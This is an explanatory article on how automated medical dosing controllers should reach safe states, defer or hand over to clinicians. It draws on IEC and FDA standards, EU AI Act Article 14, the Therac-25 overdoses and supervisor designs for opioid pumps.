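# Safe states for AI controllers in medical dosing: how a system should pause or hand over when uncertain

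## What a safe state is and how a device reaches it

A safe state is a condition of a device and its therapy in which an identified hazard does not lead to patient harm. The term comes from industrial machinery, where the safe state is usually a standstill. Stopping is often the wrong safe state for infusion pumps, insulin pumps and anaesthesia machines, because a patient who depends on a drug can be harmed by going without it. Depending on the drug and what has gone wrong, the device may have to stop delivery, hold the current rate, return to a preset rate or call a clinician. Many of these states are safe only for a limited time.

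With an ordinary infusion pump, a nurse or doctor chooses the dose and the pump delivers it. In a growing class of devices, an algorithm called the controller chooses the dose. Engineers may write its rules by hand or train it on data. Eventually a controller meets a situation it cannot handle, such as a sensor dropping out or a patient responding to the drug in a way the designers did not foresee. If the controller detects the problem, it can go to a safe state. It can also defer, which means giving no answer on the case and passing it to a person. A handover goes further by transferring control of the dosing to a person, along with the information that person needs to take over. If the controller does not detect the problem, it does none of these things, and the patient's safety depends on any other safeguards the designers built in.

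### Hazards and single faults

IEC 61508 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard on functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. It defines harm as physical injury or damage to people's health, and a hazard as "a potential source of harm". ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines a hazard the same way. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, complains that IEC 61508 explains neither "potential" nor "source". He suggests reading a hazard as a state or event that already contains most of the causes of an accident and needs only one or two more. A pump running at ten times the intended rate fits that reading well, because the patient is unhurt so far but will be injured if nobody corrects the rate in time.

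IEC 61508 defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, where risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Ladkin objects that this leaves unclear who must accept the risk. Read literally, the definition made German roads safe when he wrote, despite more than 5,000 deaths a year, because people kept driving. The definition of a safe state has the same problem because it relies on the word "safety". A glossary from Schneider Electric, a maker of industrial controls, quotes it from IEC 61511-1, the standard for process plants: "State of the process when safety is achieved". A safe state is therefore one whose remaining risk somebody has judged acceptable, and it need not be harmless. For example, stopping an opioid pump puts a patient in a safe state with respect to breathing, but may leave them in considerable pain.

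Under its scope clause, IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), does not directly apply to medical equipment that complies with the IEC 60601 series. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device manufacturers, still uses the standard's principles because, it argues, IEC 60601-1 specifies passive protections such as insulation but largely leaves active ones, such as a temperature monitor that reacts to overheating, to the designer.

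IEC 60601-1 requires a device to be single fault safe. A single fault condition exists when one means of reducing a risk is defective or one abnormal condition is present, for example when the detector for air bubbles in an infusion line has failed. The device must stay free of unacceptable risk in that condition throughout its expected service life. It must also maintain its essential performance, meaning the performance without which the risk becomes unacceptable. One of the Johner Institute's examples is a heart-lung machine, whose pump must keep pumping at the specified flow. Turning the machine off is a hazard, so "off" cannot be its safe state.

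The industrial meaning of a "safe" failure can mislead in medical dosing. Under IEC 61508-4, as Schneider Electric quotes it, a failure is "safe" when it triggers the safety function needlessly and puts the equipment into its safe state. Such a stop costs money on a conveyor belt, but if an infusion of a blood-pressure drug stops this way, the patient's blood pressure can collapse. *The Importance of Time*, from the chip maker Analog Devices, briefly allows for such cases by giving a stopped motor as the typical safe state of an electric motor, unless the motor is keeping an aeroplane in the air.

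### A simple dosing loop

A closed-loop dosing device adjusts the dose automatically from a measurement of the patient, while an open-loop device delivers a preset level without such feedback. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists the parts of a closed loop in *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023): a sensor, a control algorithm, an actuator such as a pump, and the patient, whose response to the dose changes the sensor's next reading. Its examples include insulin delivery, anaesthesia machines, ventilators that adjust oxygen, and systems that adjust blood-pressure drugs.

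An insulin pump shows the principle. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, and a very simple controller could set the insulin rate like this:

insulin rate = basal rate + K × (glucose reading − target)

The basal rate is the background supply the patient needs between meals, K is a constant that sets how strongly the pump reacts, and the rate cannot fall below zero. In an invented example with a basal rate of 1 unit per hour, a target of 110 mg/dL and K at 0.01, a reading of 210 mg/dL gives 2 units per hour and a reading of 60 mg/dL gives 0.5 units per hour. The extra insulin after a high reading lowers the next reading, so the rate falls back towards the basal rate.

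Now suppose the sensor sticks at 210. The pump keeps giving 2 units an hour while the true glucose falls below 110 and then below 60. The algorithm computes correctly, and the pump delivers the commanded dose. A safeguard that uses the same sensor doesn't help because it receives the same wrong reading. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats both the controller and its safeguard.

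Real loops have further weak points. The sensor often measures only a stand-in for the variable that matters. In FDA's example, a clip on the skin of a newborn receiving oxygen estimates the oxygen saturation of arterial blood, because continuous blood sampling may be impossible. Sensor readings also lag behind changes in the body, which itself takes time to respond to the drug. Meals, other medicines and changes of posture alter the effect of a dose, which also varies between patients and within one patient as an illness develops.

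### Why each hazard needs its own safe state

An insulin pump can cause two opposite injuries. Too much insulin lowers glucose, and severe low glucose can lead to seizures, unconsciousness and death. The pump treats this by stopping the insulin. But a person with type 1 diabetes makes little or no insulin, and without it the body burns fat and fills the blood with acidic ketones, a condition called ketoacidosis that can also kill. Stopping the pump removes the first hazard at once but begins the second, which takes some hours to become dangerous.

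Other drugs have the same structure, with different actions in the middle column and very different speeds.

| Hazard | Action that counters it | What follows if the action lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Too much insulin | Stop the insulin | Ketoacidosis |
| No valid glucose reading | Return to the preset basal rate | High or low glucose, if the preset rate does not suit the patient that day |
| Too much opioid, slowed breathing | Stop the opioid | Untreated pain |
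| Loss of a blood-pressure drug | Keep the drug running at the last or a preset rate | Pressure drifts as the patient's need changes |
| Too much anaesthetic during surgery | Reduce the anaesthetic | The patient may wake |

The right safe state depends on which hazard is present, and some faults hide which one it is. When a glucose sensor fails, neither stopping nor continuing delivery is clearly right, and the preset basal rate is a compromise between them. Safe mitigations also differ between patient populations, environments of use and clinical workflows, as FDA notes. A pump that stops and sounds an alarm may be adequate in intensive care but not for someone asleep alone at home.

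### Time to harm

Time to harm is how long a device can stay faulty or paused before injury to the patient becomes likely. IEC 61508 has a closely related term, process safety time. Analog Devices quotes the definition from part 4 of the standard, in which this period runs from the failure to the latest moment when corrective action can be completed and still prevent the hazardous event. *Process Safety Time*, from the industrial equipment users' association EEMUA, defines the period as ending at the event itself.

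For a motor with a good brake the two end points lie close together. For a drug they can lie far apart, because a dose already under the skin goes on working after the pump stops. Dosing therefore needs the stricter reading, with the clock ending at the last moment when action still helps. Any safeguard that works by detecting a fault and calling a person then has to satisfy

detection time + switching time + human response time < time to harm

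EEMUA adds that the safety system should be fast enough under worst-case conditions. In a hospital, that means it should protect the patient who deteriorates fastest, even when fault detection and the nurse's arrival are as slow as is plausible. Suppose a patient can tolerate a fault for ten minutes. If the device detects the fault in two minutes, switches in a few seconds and a nurse arrives in five minutes, there are almost three minutes to spare. If the nurse takes nine minutes, the full response takes just over eleven minutes and the patient is injured.

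A well-chosen safe state makes this condition easier to meet because it gives people more time to respond. The device must still detect the fault and stop giving excess insulin before low glucose causes harm, but the person on the way to help then has until ketoacidosis threatens, which takes longer. Some of that time may already have passed when the alarm sounds. If the fault was a blocked tube, the patient has been without insulin since the blockage, so an alarm two hours later leaves two hours less to respond.

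If a fault goes undetected, detection time has no upper limit, so the inequality fails for every drug, however slowly the harm develops.

### The FDA guidance of 2023

FDA published a draft of its closed-loop guidance in December 2021 and the final version on 29 September 2023. The guidance is not binding, so its "should" statements are recommendations and manufacturers may satisfy the law in other ways. It describes what FDA would like to see in an application to market a closed-loop device, and for much of the detail it refers manufacturers to IEC 60601-1-10, the standard on developing closed-loop controllers for medical equipment.

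A closed-loop device handles trouble mainly through a fallback mode, which it enters when it detects a fault and stops automatic control. In FDA's example, a drug-delivery device whose sensor comes loose notifies the user and can switch to open loop, continuing the drug at a preset level. For the handover, its display should show how much drug the patient received under automatic control, the history of vital signs, why the mode changed and how to resolve the problem. Before automatic control resumes, the device should prompt the user to enter any therapy given in the meantime. Without that entry, the device's running total of the drug would be too low, and a limit on the total would no longer protect the patient.

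FDA defines entrance criteria as the information about the patient, the device and the surroundings that the device receives to begin an automated mode. The algorithm should have enough information about the patient before it starts to dose. Exit criteria are the information that the user receives when an automated mode is ending, although the term sounds like a threshold for switching off. FDA separately advises manufacturers to define criteria for every switch between modes and to show them on the interface, so that users do not mistake one mode for another.

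FDA also suggests dose limits, which can cap the rate, the total over a period and how quickly the rate changes. The total can include drug that has been delivered but has not yet taken effect. For a drug with an approved label, the limits can follow the label. Some therapies also need a minimum. For example, a machine that mixes oxygen with anaesthetic gas should never deliver less than 21% oxygen, roughly the share in ordinary air.

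FDA comes close to stating the inequality in words when it discusses user reaction time. If a fallback mode relies on a person, the manufacturer should consider how fast that person can react, what access and training they need, and how soon they must respond to prevent a hazardous situation. The manufacturer should then verify that users can perform the task, and the device should not impede a user who takes over.

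FDA's list of hazards that a closed loop can create in its users includes complacency, automation bias (the tendency to believe an automatic system without checking), loss of awareness of the patient's state, and loss of skill. All of them plausibly lengthen the time a user takes to respond, so a response time measured with alert volunteers in a test room may be too short. Because such errors are not always predictable, FDA recommends that any clinical studies record how users respond when real faults occur and the device switches to its fallback mode.

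The guidance offers little on machine learning. FDA states that the document "is not intended to provide specific recommendations" on that part of a design. Manufacturers should instead discuss a learned controller with the agency through its Q-Submission programme, which provides feedback before an application. FDA does want them to describe the model, the training process, the data, and how well the patients in the data represent the intended ones. This documentation is useful, but it does not settle when a learned controller should stop, or how anyone would establish that a patient lies outside what it learned. IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), the current consolidated version of IEC 60601-1-10, expressly covers neural networks, so the general provisions on fallback still apply to a learned controller as they do to a hand-written one.

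### Faults that nobody has detected

Under FDA's definition of fallback mode, which it took from IEC 60601-1-10, a device enters the mode "due to detection of a fault", so a device that detects no fault stays in automatic control.

The word "fault" narrows the definition further. The glossary in Elahi's *Safety Risk Management for Medical Devices* (2022) defines a fault as an anomalous condition of a part, and a failure as the inability of something to achieve its purpose, which can happen without a fault. A learned controller that gives too much insulin to a patient unlike those in its training data has failed in this sense, even though no part is broken and a self-test would find nothing. FDA's advice is somewhat wider than its definition, because it asks manufacturers to design for the detection of "unsafe conditions", including disturbances that come from the patient, but the device must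 still detect a condition before it enters the safe state.

A closed loop can also hide a patient's deterioration. FDA describes a device that keeps a vital sign steady by automatically adjusting the therapy as the patient gets worse. Because the vital sign stays in range, the patient monitor's alarm does not sound. Without the device, somebody would have noticed either the alarm or the need to keep raising the dose by hand.

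The Johner Institute advises manufacturers to treat a fault as part of the normal condition if nobody can detect it or estimate its probability. Software faults are systematic, built in at the design stage, and IEC concedes in the introduction to its 2010 edition that the probability of systematic failures cannot, in general, be calculated. Applied strictly, the advice would therefore make a wrong dose command from the controller part of the normal condition, and the device would have to stay safe despite both that command and one further fault. A controller cannot meet this requirement alone, so it needs outside protection. The four main options are expiring commands, fixed dose limits, an independent monitor, and a default therapy that needs no command.

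An expiring command is a dosing instruction or permission that lapses after a fixed time unless the controller or a supervising system renews it. If it lasts at most 30 minutes, a controller that crashes or loses its radio link can leave a wrong rate running for no longer than that, even if nobody detects the failure. Designers can set the interval shorter than the time to harm, as the timing analysis of one opioid pump does. Expiry doesn't protect against a controller that is still running but wrong, because it will keep renewing the wrong command.

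A fixed dose limit covers part of that case. It stops the device from delivering more than the limit, whatever led the controller to command more. In terms of the inequality, it lengthens the time to harm, since a smaller excess takes longer to injure. But a limit high enough for a large adult who responds poorly to insulin can still allow a harmful dose for a small adult who responds strongly, and a limit on the rate alone does not prevent a moderate overdose that lasts all night.

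An independent monitor is a separate, usually simpler component that can block or replace the controller's dose. It is the only one of the four mechanisms that depends on detecting a problem, though a component other than the controller does the detecting. Its effectiveness depends on how separate it is from the controller. The Johner Institute points out that two identical channels protect against random breakdowns, such as those caused by ageing parts, but a design error or software bug appears in both. Guarding against those errors requires channels with different hardware, compilers, libraries or development teams. These differences don't help if both channels share a faulty sensor. If one sensor reports air in an infusion line and another reports none, the device has no obvious way of telling which is right, and a design that shuts down at every disagreement can put patients at greater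 risk than a single channel would. The monitor can also break unnoticed, so its faults must be detected before the controller fails.

A default therapy is what the patient receives when there is no valid command from the controller. It might be no drug at all, or a basal rate stored in the pump. A command that expires needs a default therapy to replace it. Engineers at Los Alamos National Laboratory call a system "fail-safe" if, roughly, it reaches a safe state and stays safe when a component loses its activation energy. Drug pumps only partly meet this definition. A stored basal rate continues if the pump loses the controller, but when the battery is empty the patient gets no drug.

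The European text of the first edition of IEC 61508, CENELEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2001), omits the concept of "fail safe" as unsuited to the full range of complex systems, but recognizes some value in it where complexity is low and the ways of failing are well defined. That is a good argument for keeping the default therapy in the simplest part of the device, well separated from a learned controller. The default may still be medically unsuitable, because it was chosen in advance and the patient's needs may have changed since.

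### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, also uses the term "safe state". Article 14 covers human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many AI-enabled medical devices. Providers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

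The Act does not define the safe state. This is the difficult part for a dosing device, because a button that only cuts off the drug would halt the system but could injure the patient. For each hazard, the manufacturer has to work out what the therapy should do after someone presses the button. The provision also depends on a person noticing that something is wrong, and the fallback mode depends on the device detecting a fault, so neither rule protects against an error that both the person and the device miss.

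Medical devices do not have to meet Article 14 yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk obligations. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July and sets fixed dates, whereas an earlier plan made the start depend on when supporting measures were ready. A table from FEDIL, the Luxembourg business federation, shows that the date for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The law firm Freshfields says the obligations themselves have not changed.

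The political agreement left medical technologies under both the AI Act and the EU's device regulations, according to the *AI Digital Health Newsletter* from MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association. A separate Commission proposal of December 2025 would make the device regulations the primary framework, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. If the EU adopts it, how Article 14 applies to a dosing device could change before August 2028.

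## Therac-25: a radiation machine that could be resumed after a fault

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company. Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven of them. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. Three died from the overdose or its complications, although one already had terminal cancer. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the events from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. They could not obtain details of how AECL developed and managed its software, so they inferred much of that history.

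A doctor prescribed the dose, and the Therac-25's software only set up the beam and switched it on and off. The safe state was also much simpler than an insulin pump's, because a patient can wait some minutes for radiation without harm. In all four accidents for which a record of the stop exists, the machine switched its beam off, but in three of them the operator then switched it back on with a single key.

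### The beam and the turntable

The Therac-25 accelerated electrons into a narrow beam that was dangerous to living tissue. For shallow tumours, magnets spread the electrons over a wider area to a safe concentration. For deeper tumours, the electrons struck a metal target and produced X-rays, which then passed through a cone-shaped filter that evened out the beam. The filter absorbed so much radiation that X-ray treatment needed an electron current about 100 times as strong as electron treatment did.

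A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each kind of treatment, including the ion chambers that measured the dose. A third position held a mirror and a lamp that showed the operator where the beam would fall. It had no ion chamber because the designers expected no beam there. The main hazard of such a machine is that the strong current used for X-rays comes on while the turntable is in the wrong position.

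### Suspension and pause

When the Therac-25 detected a fault, it stopped in one of two ways. After a "treatment suspend", the operator had to reset the whole machine. After a "treatment pause", the operator could resume the treatment with the same settings by pressing the P key, for "proceed". The machine allowed this five times before it suspended the treatment.

Pauses were routine. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Many error messages were just the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to the messages. Her instructors had told her about so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

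In July 1985, a Therac-25 in Hamilton, Ontario, paused five seconds into a patient's treatment and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed P to resume, and the same thing happened. After four restarts and a fifth pause, the machine suspended the treatment. A technician found nothing wrong, and the clinic treated six more patients that day. An AECL technician later estimated that the Hamilton patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads. The rad is an older unit of absorbed radiation, and a typical single treatment is about 200 rads.

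Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to make dose-rate malfunctions suspend the treatment, which would have removed the option of pressing P to resume. Leveson and Turner report that AECL instead reduced the number of restarts allowed from five to three. The regulator's request was still pending when the next accidents happened.

### The accidents at Tyler

On 21 March 1986, a man came to the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler for an electron treatment of 180 rads to his back. The operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up and changed it to "e" for electrons. She returned to the bottom of the screen, where the machine displayed "verified" and "beam ready", and switched the beam on.

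Her correction had taken less than eight seconds, and the software had missed part of it. This is a race condition, an error that depends on the order in which simultaneous tasks happen to finish. Leveson and Turner explain the sequence using AECL's description of the code:

1. When the cursor first reached the bottom line, the software treated the prescription as complete. It looked up the beam settings for X-rays and started to set the magnets that bend the beam, which takes about eight seconds.
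2. During this time, the software was meant to watch for edits. A programming error switched off that check after the first of several delays, so it missed any later edit.
3. A separate task read the corrected entry and moved the turntable to the electron position.
4. The machine now had the beam settings for X-rays and the turntable position for electrons. The software apparently had no check that compared the two.

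The machine paused treatment almost at once and displayed the message "Malfunction 54". A sheet on its side explained the number only as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose was either too high or too low. Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her book on system safety, adds that AECL had expected to use these messages only during its own development.

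The display showed 6 units delivered out of the 202 requested, but later simulations suggest that the patient had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, on a spot about one centimetre across. The beam was too intense for the ion chambers to measure, so they saturated and indicated a low dose.

The display showed a small underdose and a routine pause, so the operator pressed P to resume treatment. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to fetch help when the second burst hit his arm. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He died of complications five months later.

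Two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day but could not reproduce the malfunction. They suggested an electrical fault, but an independent engineering firm found none. The centre put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same quick correction for another patient, and Malfunction 54 appeared again. This time the audio monitor was working, and she heard him moaning. She ran into the room without pressing P to resume treatment, but he died three weeks later, so a stricter rule for resuming would not have saved him.

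The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could produce the error at will, and found that it depended on the speed of the editing. His first measurement gave about 804 rads, but he realised the ion chamber had saturated. After extending its range, he concluded the dose was above 4,000 rads. AECL's test gave 25,000 rads at the centre of the beam.

The machine's automatic stop needed three high readings in a row and took about 0.3 seconds, and by then the patient had already received the overdose. In terms of the earlier inequality, detection and switching took longer than the time to harm, even without counting any human response time.

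### What the Therac-20's hardware had done

The software of an earlier machine, the Therac-20, contained the same error. At the University of Chicago, where students trained on a Therac-20, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped up to three times a week whenever a new class started. After hearing about the accidents in Tyler, he experimented with the unusual edits beginners made to the settings. Certain sequences of edits blew the fuses, and he traced the failures to the bug that had injured the patients in Tyler.

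The Therac-20 harmed no patients because it had hardware interlocks, devices that keep a machine from running until a required condition holds. Separate circuits monitored the spreading of the electron beam and kept the beam from turning on if something was wrong. The Therac-20 was based on a machine that hospitals had already used without a computer, and it kept that machine's protections. When AECL designed the Therac-25 around computer control, it decided not to duplicate all of this hardware and relied on software for much of the checking.

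The circuits in the Therac-20 responded to the state of the beam, regardless of which software error had caused it. They also hid the error, because a blown fuse looked like an ordinary nuisance. AECL could therefore reuse code that seemed to have a good record, although much of that record was due to the hardware. AECL's March 1983 safety analysis excluded remaining programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ that the computer would select the wrong energy, without justifying the number.

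A second accident at Yakima, Washington, in January 1987 had a different software cause. The computer both positioned the turntable and checked its position. While waiting for the setup to finish, the software added one to a counter on every pass through a routine, and it carried out the check only if the counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button when the counter was at zero, and the beam came on at full energy with the turntable still in the mirror position.

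The prescription was for 86 rads in total. The machine paused after five or six seconds without showing a dose, and the operator pressed P to resume treatment. AECL estimated that each attempt delivered 4,000 to 5,000 rads, so resuming roughly doubled the overdose.

One programming error was enough to cause each of these accidents, so the Therac-25 was not single fault safe under today's device standard. The software checks were not an adequate substitute for the interlocks because they ran on the same computer as the functions they checked and relied on the same unsynchronised variables. In *The Therac-25*, a review written thirty years later, Leveson (2017) finds that designers of medical devices, aircraft and nuclear plants still often replace hardware protections with software. She adds that where hardware backups remain, software often controls them.

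### The six overdoses

Leveson and Turner give the following details. The doses are uncertain, because clinics that simulated the faults got very different results on different machines.

| Place and date | Dose display | Restarts with P | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marietta, June 1985 | No record | Unknown | One or two doses of 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
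| Hamilton, July 1985 | No dose | 4 | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip injury; died of cancer |
| Yakima, December 1985 | No record | Unknown | Much lower than in 1987 | Surgery; minor disability |
| Tyler, March 1986 | 6 of 202 units | 1 | 16,500–25,000 | Died after five months |
| Tyler, April 1986 | No record | 0 | Up to 25,000 in AECL's test | Died after three weeks |
| Yakima, January 1987 | No dose from the treatment beam | 1 | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April 1987 |

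### The corrective measures

After the Hamilton accident, AECL blamed a faulty switch on the turntable, although it could not reproduce the fault. It modified the switches and claimed that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. Staff at Yakima later cited this claim as a reason they had not suspected the machine when their first patient developed burns.

AECL first responded to the Tyler accidents by telling hospitals in a letter to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and fix its contacts open, for instance with electrical tape. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the hazard. In May 1986 it declared the machine defective and demanded a corrective action plan, which AECL revised five times. AECL wanted to keep the pause for some dose-rate and beam-tilt malfunctions, but the FDA insisted on suspension, and AECL agreed in December 1986.

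Hospitals had not yet received the changes when the January accident happened. An AECL manager said the changes would have prevented it. The FDA nevertheless concluded that the plan was insufficient without a hardware interlock on the turntable. In February 1987, the American and Canadian authorities had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine use of the machine, and the advice stood until August.

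Under the final plan, every interruption related to dose measurement suspended the treatment, and the operator had to enter all the settings again. An independent circuit stopped the beam after a single pulse above a fixed threshold. In AECL's first version of the plan, only administrative staff could reset this circuit. A separate sensor showed operators the turntable's position, and interlocks kept the beam off when the turntable was in the mirror position or between positions. AECL replaced the numbered malfunction messages with meaningful ones. A consultant who inspected the code for spreading the beam and selecting its energy could not establish high confidence in it. AECL then added interlocks for both functions that were independent of the computer.

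The single-pulse circuit was independent of the software but still used the signals from the ion chambers. It could work even if a sensor saturated, because it only had to detect that a pulse was too large, not how large. It could not be the only protection, because the turntable's mirror position had no ion chamber. That gap is a good reason for the FDA to have insisted on the turntable interlock.

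### When a paused device may resume

A pause is safe only if resuming requires evidence that its cause is gone. Therac-25 operators could resume treatment by pressing the P key without any such evidence. AECL limited restarts to five, and later to three, which reduced how many times an operator could repeat a mistake but did not make each restart any safer if the fault remained.

Failing to find a fault is weak evidence that it is gone. The technician at Hamilton found nothing, and neither did the engineers at Tyler, where the machine gave another fatal overdose within days of returning to service. Before the machine is restarted, someone should either find and correct the cause or confirm with an independent measurement that the hazardous condition is absent. Re-entering all the settings is a weaker safeguard. It would probably have cleared the mismatch at Tyler, unless the operator made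 another quick correction, but it would not have fixed the counter at Yakima.

Requiring a full reset after every malfunction would have delayed many treatments at the clinic that had 40 malfunctions on some days, and staff under that pressure may look for ways around the rule. AECL had already made data entry faster, and less safe, because operators complained about the time it took. The manufacturer therefore has to reduce needless stops as well as make restarting harder. Leveson recommends making it easy to enter or stay in a safe state and hard to take actions that could lead out of it.

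A device that measures the delivered dose wrongly cannot decide whether to continue. According to the display at Tyler, 196 of the 202 units remained. If AECL had added a rule that allowed a restart only when the measured dose was below the prescribed dose, the machine would have passed that test and given the second burst anyway. The decision needs information that doesn't depend on the faulty measurement, and Leveson and Turner note that the patients' reactions were the only real indication of how serious the problem was.

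A second dose sensor can provide that information. Clinics in Yakima and Halifax chose to add a fixed ion chamber, which AECL offered as an option outside the corrective plan. But the second sensor must cover the dose range of the worst fault, or it may saturate along with the first.

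## Opioid pumps that stop unless permission is renewed

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and Massachusetts General Hospital designed a pain-relief system that, unlike the Therac-25, measures the patient's response. A finger sensor tracks blood oxygen, and a computer stops the opioid pump if the readings suggest an overdose. In the first version, the pump ran until it received a command to stop. In the revised version, the computer has to keep renewing the pump's permission to run, and the pump stops by itself if the permission lapses.

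### Patient-controlled analgesia

In patient-controlled analgesia (PCA), the patient presses a button to request a dose of an opioid, often after surgery. *Specialized Infusions*, a WTCS nursing text, lists morphine, hydromorphone and fentanyl among the usual drugs. The pump may also deliver the drug continuously at a basal rate a caregiver sets. Patients need very different amounts, and some would rather have more pain than the nausea opioids can cause. The medical education site OpenAnesthesia shows that PCA keeps the opioid concentration in the target range more of the time than intermittent doses do.

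Opioids weaken the brain's drive to breathe. After an overdose, breathing becomes slow and shallow, carbon dioxide builds up, blood oxygen falls, and the patient can die. Patient-controlled analgesia (PCA) has a natural safeguard, because a very drowsy patient stops pressing the button for more doses. The safeguard fails if a relative or nurse presses the button for the patient, and it doesn't stop the basal rate, which the pump delivers continuously.

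Pumps also limit the number of doses they deliver. *A Safety Argument Strategy for PCA Closed-Loop Systems* (Feng, King and colleagues, 2014) reports that patients still receive too much when someone programs the pump wrongly, loads the wrong concentration of drug, or overestimates how much the patient can tolerate. A dose limit gives little protection against these errors because it depends on the same settings and assumptions. If the drug is five times as concentrated as the label states, a pump that keeps to its limit can still deliver five times the intended maximum.

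Stopping the opioid is the safe state when the hazard is overdose, because the body gradually clears the drug and nobody needs an opioid to keep breathing, but it can leave the patient in pain. *Physiological Closed-loop Controllers for MDCPS* (Mangharam and Pappas, 2010) treats overdose as the only outcome to avoid with patient-controlled analgesia (PCA), in contrast to insulin. This greatly simplifies the design, but the safety analysis then gives no weight to pain relief.

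Stopping the pump does not remove the drug already in the body, so a patient in trouble still needs help. *Rationale and Architecture Principles for Medical Application Platforms* quotes a statement that endorses automatically stopping patient-controlled analgesia (PCA) but calls it critical that any monitoring system reliably summon a competent professional to the bedside.

### The pump that ran until told to stop

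The system consists of a pulse oximeter, a computer called the supervisor, and the pump. The oximeter clips to the patient's finger and shines light through it to measure heart rate and oxygen saturation, the percentage of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen. It sends both readings over a network to the supervisor. If they suggest that the patient's breathing is failing, the supervisor sends the pump a command to stop.

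The supervisor is an independent monitor rather than a controller. The caregiver's settings and the patient's button still determine the dose, and the supervisor can only block it.

In *Toward Patient Safety in Closed-Loop Medical Device Systems*, Arney, Pajic and colleagues (2010) studied a simple controller from earlier literature and found that it did not ensure the patient's safety under certain failures. In this first version, the pump needed no contact with the supervisor to keep running. If the network failed during an overdose, the stop command never arrived and the pump continued at its programmed rate. The absence of a message could mean that the patient was healthy or that a cable was broken, and the pump kept running in either case.

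### The timing requirement

Even with a working network, the stop command has to take effect in time. Mangharam and Pappas divide the patient's condition into safe, alarming and critical regions according to oxygen saturation. The supervisor should stop the pump when the patient enters the alarming region. They define t_crit as the shortest time that the patient can spend there before becoming critical, and they require the total delay to be no longer than that. Their worst-case delays are:

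| Source of delay | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Pulse oximeter | 1 |
| Network | 0.5 |
| Supervisor's algorithm | 0.2 |
| Pump's response to the command | 0.1 |
| Pump coming to a stop | 2 |
| Total | 3.8 |

The system therefore meets the requirement if t_crit is at least 3.8 seconds. This is the earlier inequality for time to harm without the human response term, because the pump stops on its own.

The value of t_crit depends on the patient. In the simplest model that Mangharam and Pappas use, saturation falls quickly at first and then levels off:

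saturation at time t = C_min + A × e^(−αt)

C_min is the level at which saturation would eventually settle, A is how far above that level it starts, and α sets how fast it falls. If H₁ is the saturation at which the alarming region begins and H₂ the one at which the critical region begins, solving for the two crossing times and subtracting gives

t_crit = (1/α) × ln[(H₁ − C_min) / (H₂ − C_min)]

For a hypothetical patient, the alarming region begins at 90% saturation, the critical region begins at 80%, and α is 0.01 per second. If saturation is heading for 70%, t_crit is about 69 seconds. With more drug in the body, it might be heading for 60%, which cuts t_crit to about 41 seconds. If it would settle above 80%, the patient never becomes critical. In the first two cases, 3.8 seconds is a small part of the time available.

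A real patient's α and C_min are unknown, so Mangharam and Pappas also let the model's parameters vary within set regions and bound t_crit across them. A safe design has to use the shortest t_crit within those bounds. For more complicated models, they find t_crit by simulation instead of a formula.

The inequality only ensures that the pump has stopped by the time the patient would become critical. If the pump stops one second before that point, the opioid already in the blood could still make the patient critical. Ruling this out requires a separate check on the patient's oxygen saturation.

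### What simulation and model checking established

*Model-Driven Safety Analysis of Closed-Loop Medical Systems* (Pajic, Mangharam and colleagues, 2012) combines two methods, the first of which is simulating a detailed model of the patient and devices. The patient model comes from earlier work on intravenous anaesthetics and uses three compartments to represent the drug's movement between blood and tissue. Simulation shows how saturation changes from moment to moment, what happens when a part fails, and roughly how long t_crit is. However, each run covers only one patient and one sequence of events, so even many successful runs may miss a dangerous combination.

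The second method, model checking, examines every sequence of events that a simplified model allows. The researchers used UPPAAL, a tool for models in which the timing of events matters, and took the time values from the simulations. They verified three properties:

- The patient never enters the critical region.
- Whenever the patient enters the alarming region, the pump eventually stops.
- Once saturation has dropped below a further level, which they call the pain threshold, it eventually rises above it again.

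The first property closes the gap in the timing inequality, at least within the model, because it concerns the patient rather than the pump.

A safety result about a simplified patient model is useful only if the simplification does not understate the danger. If the simplified patient can deteriorate at least as fast as the patient in the detailed model, a system that protects the simplified patient also protects the detailed one. Pajic and colleagues show that their two models are related in this way, so their analysis is conservative relative to the detailed model. However, nobody has proved that the detailed model covers every real patient.

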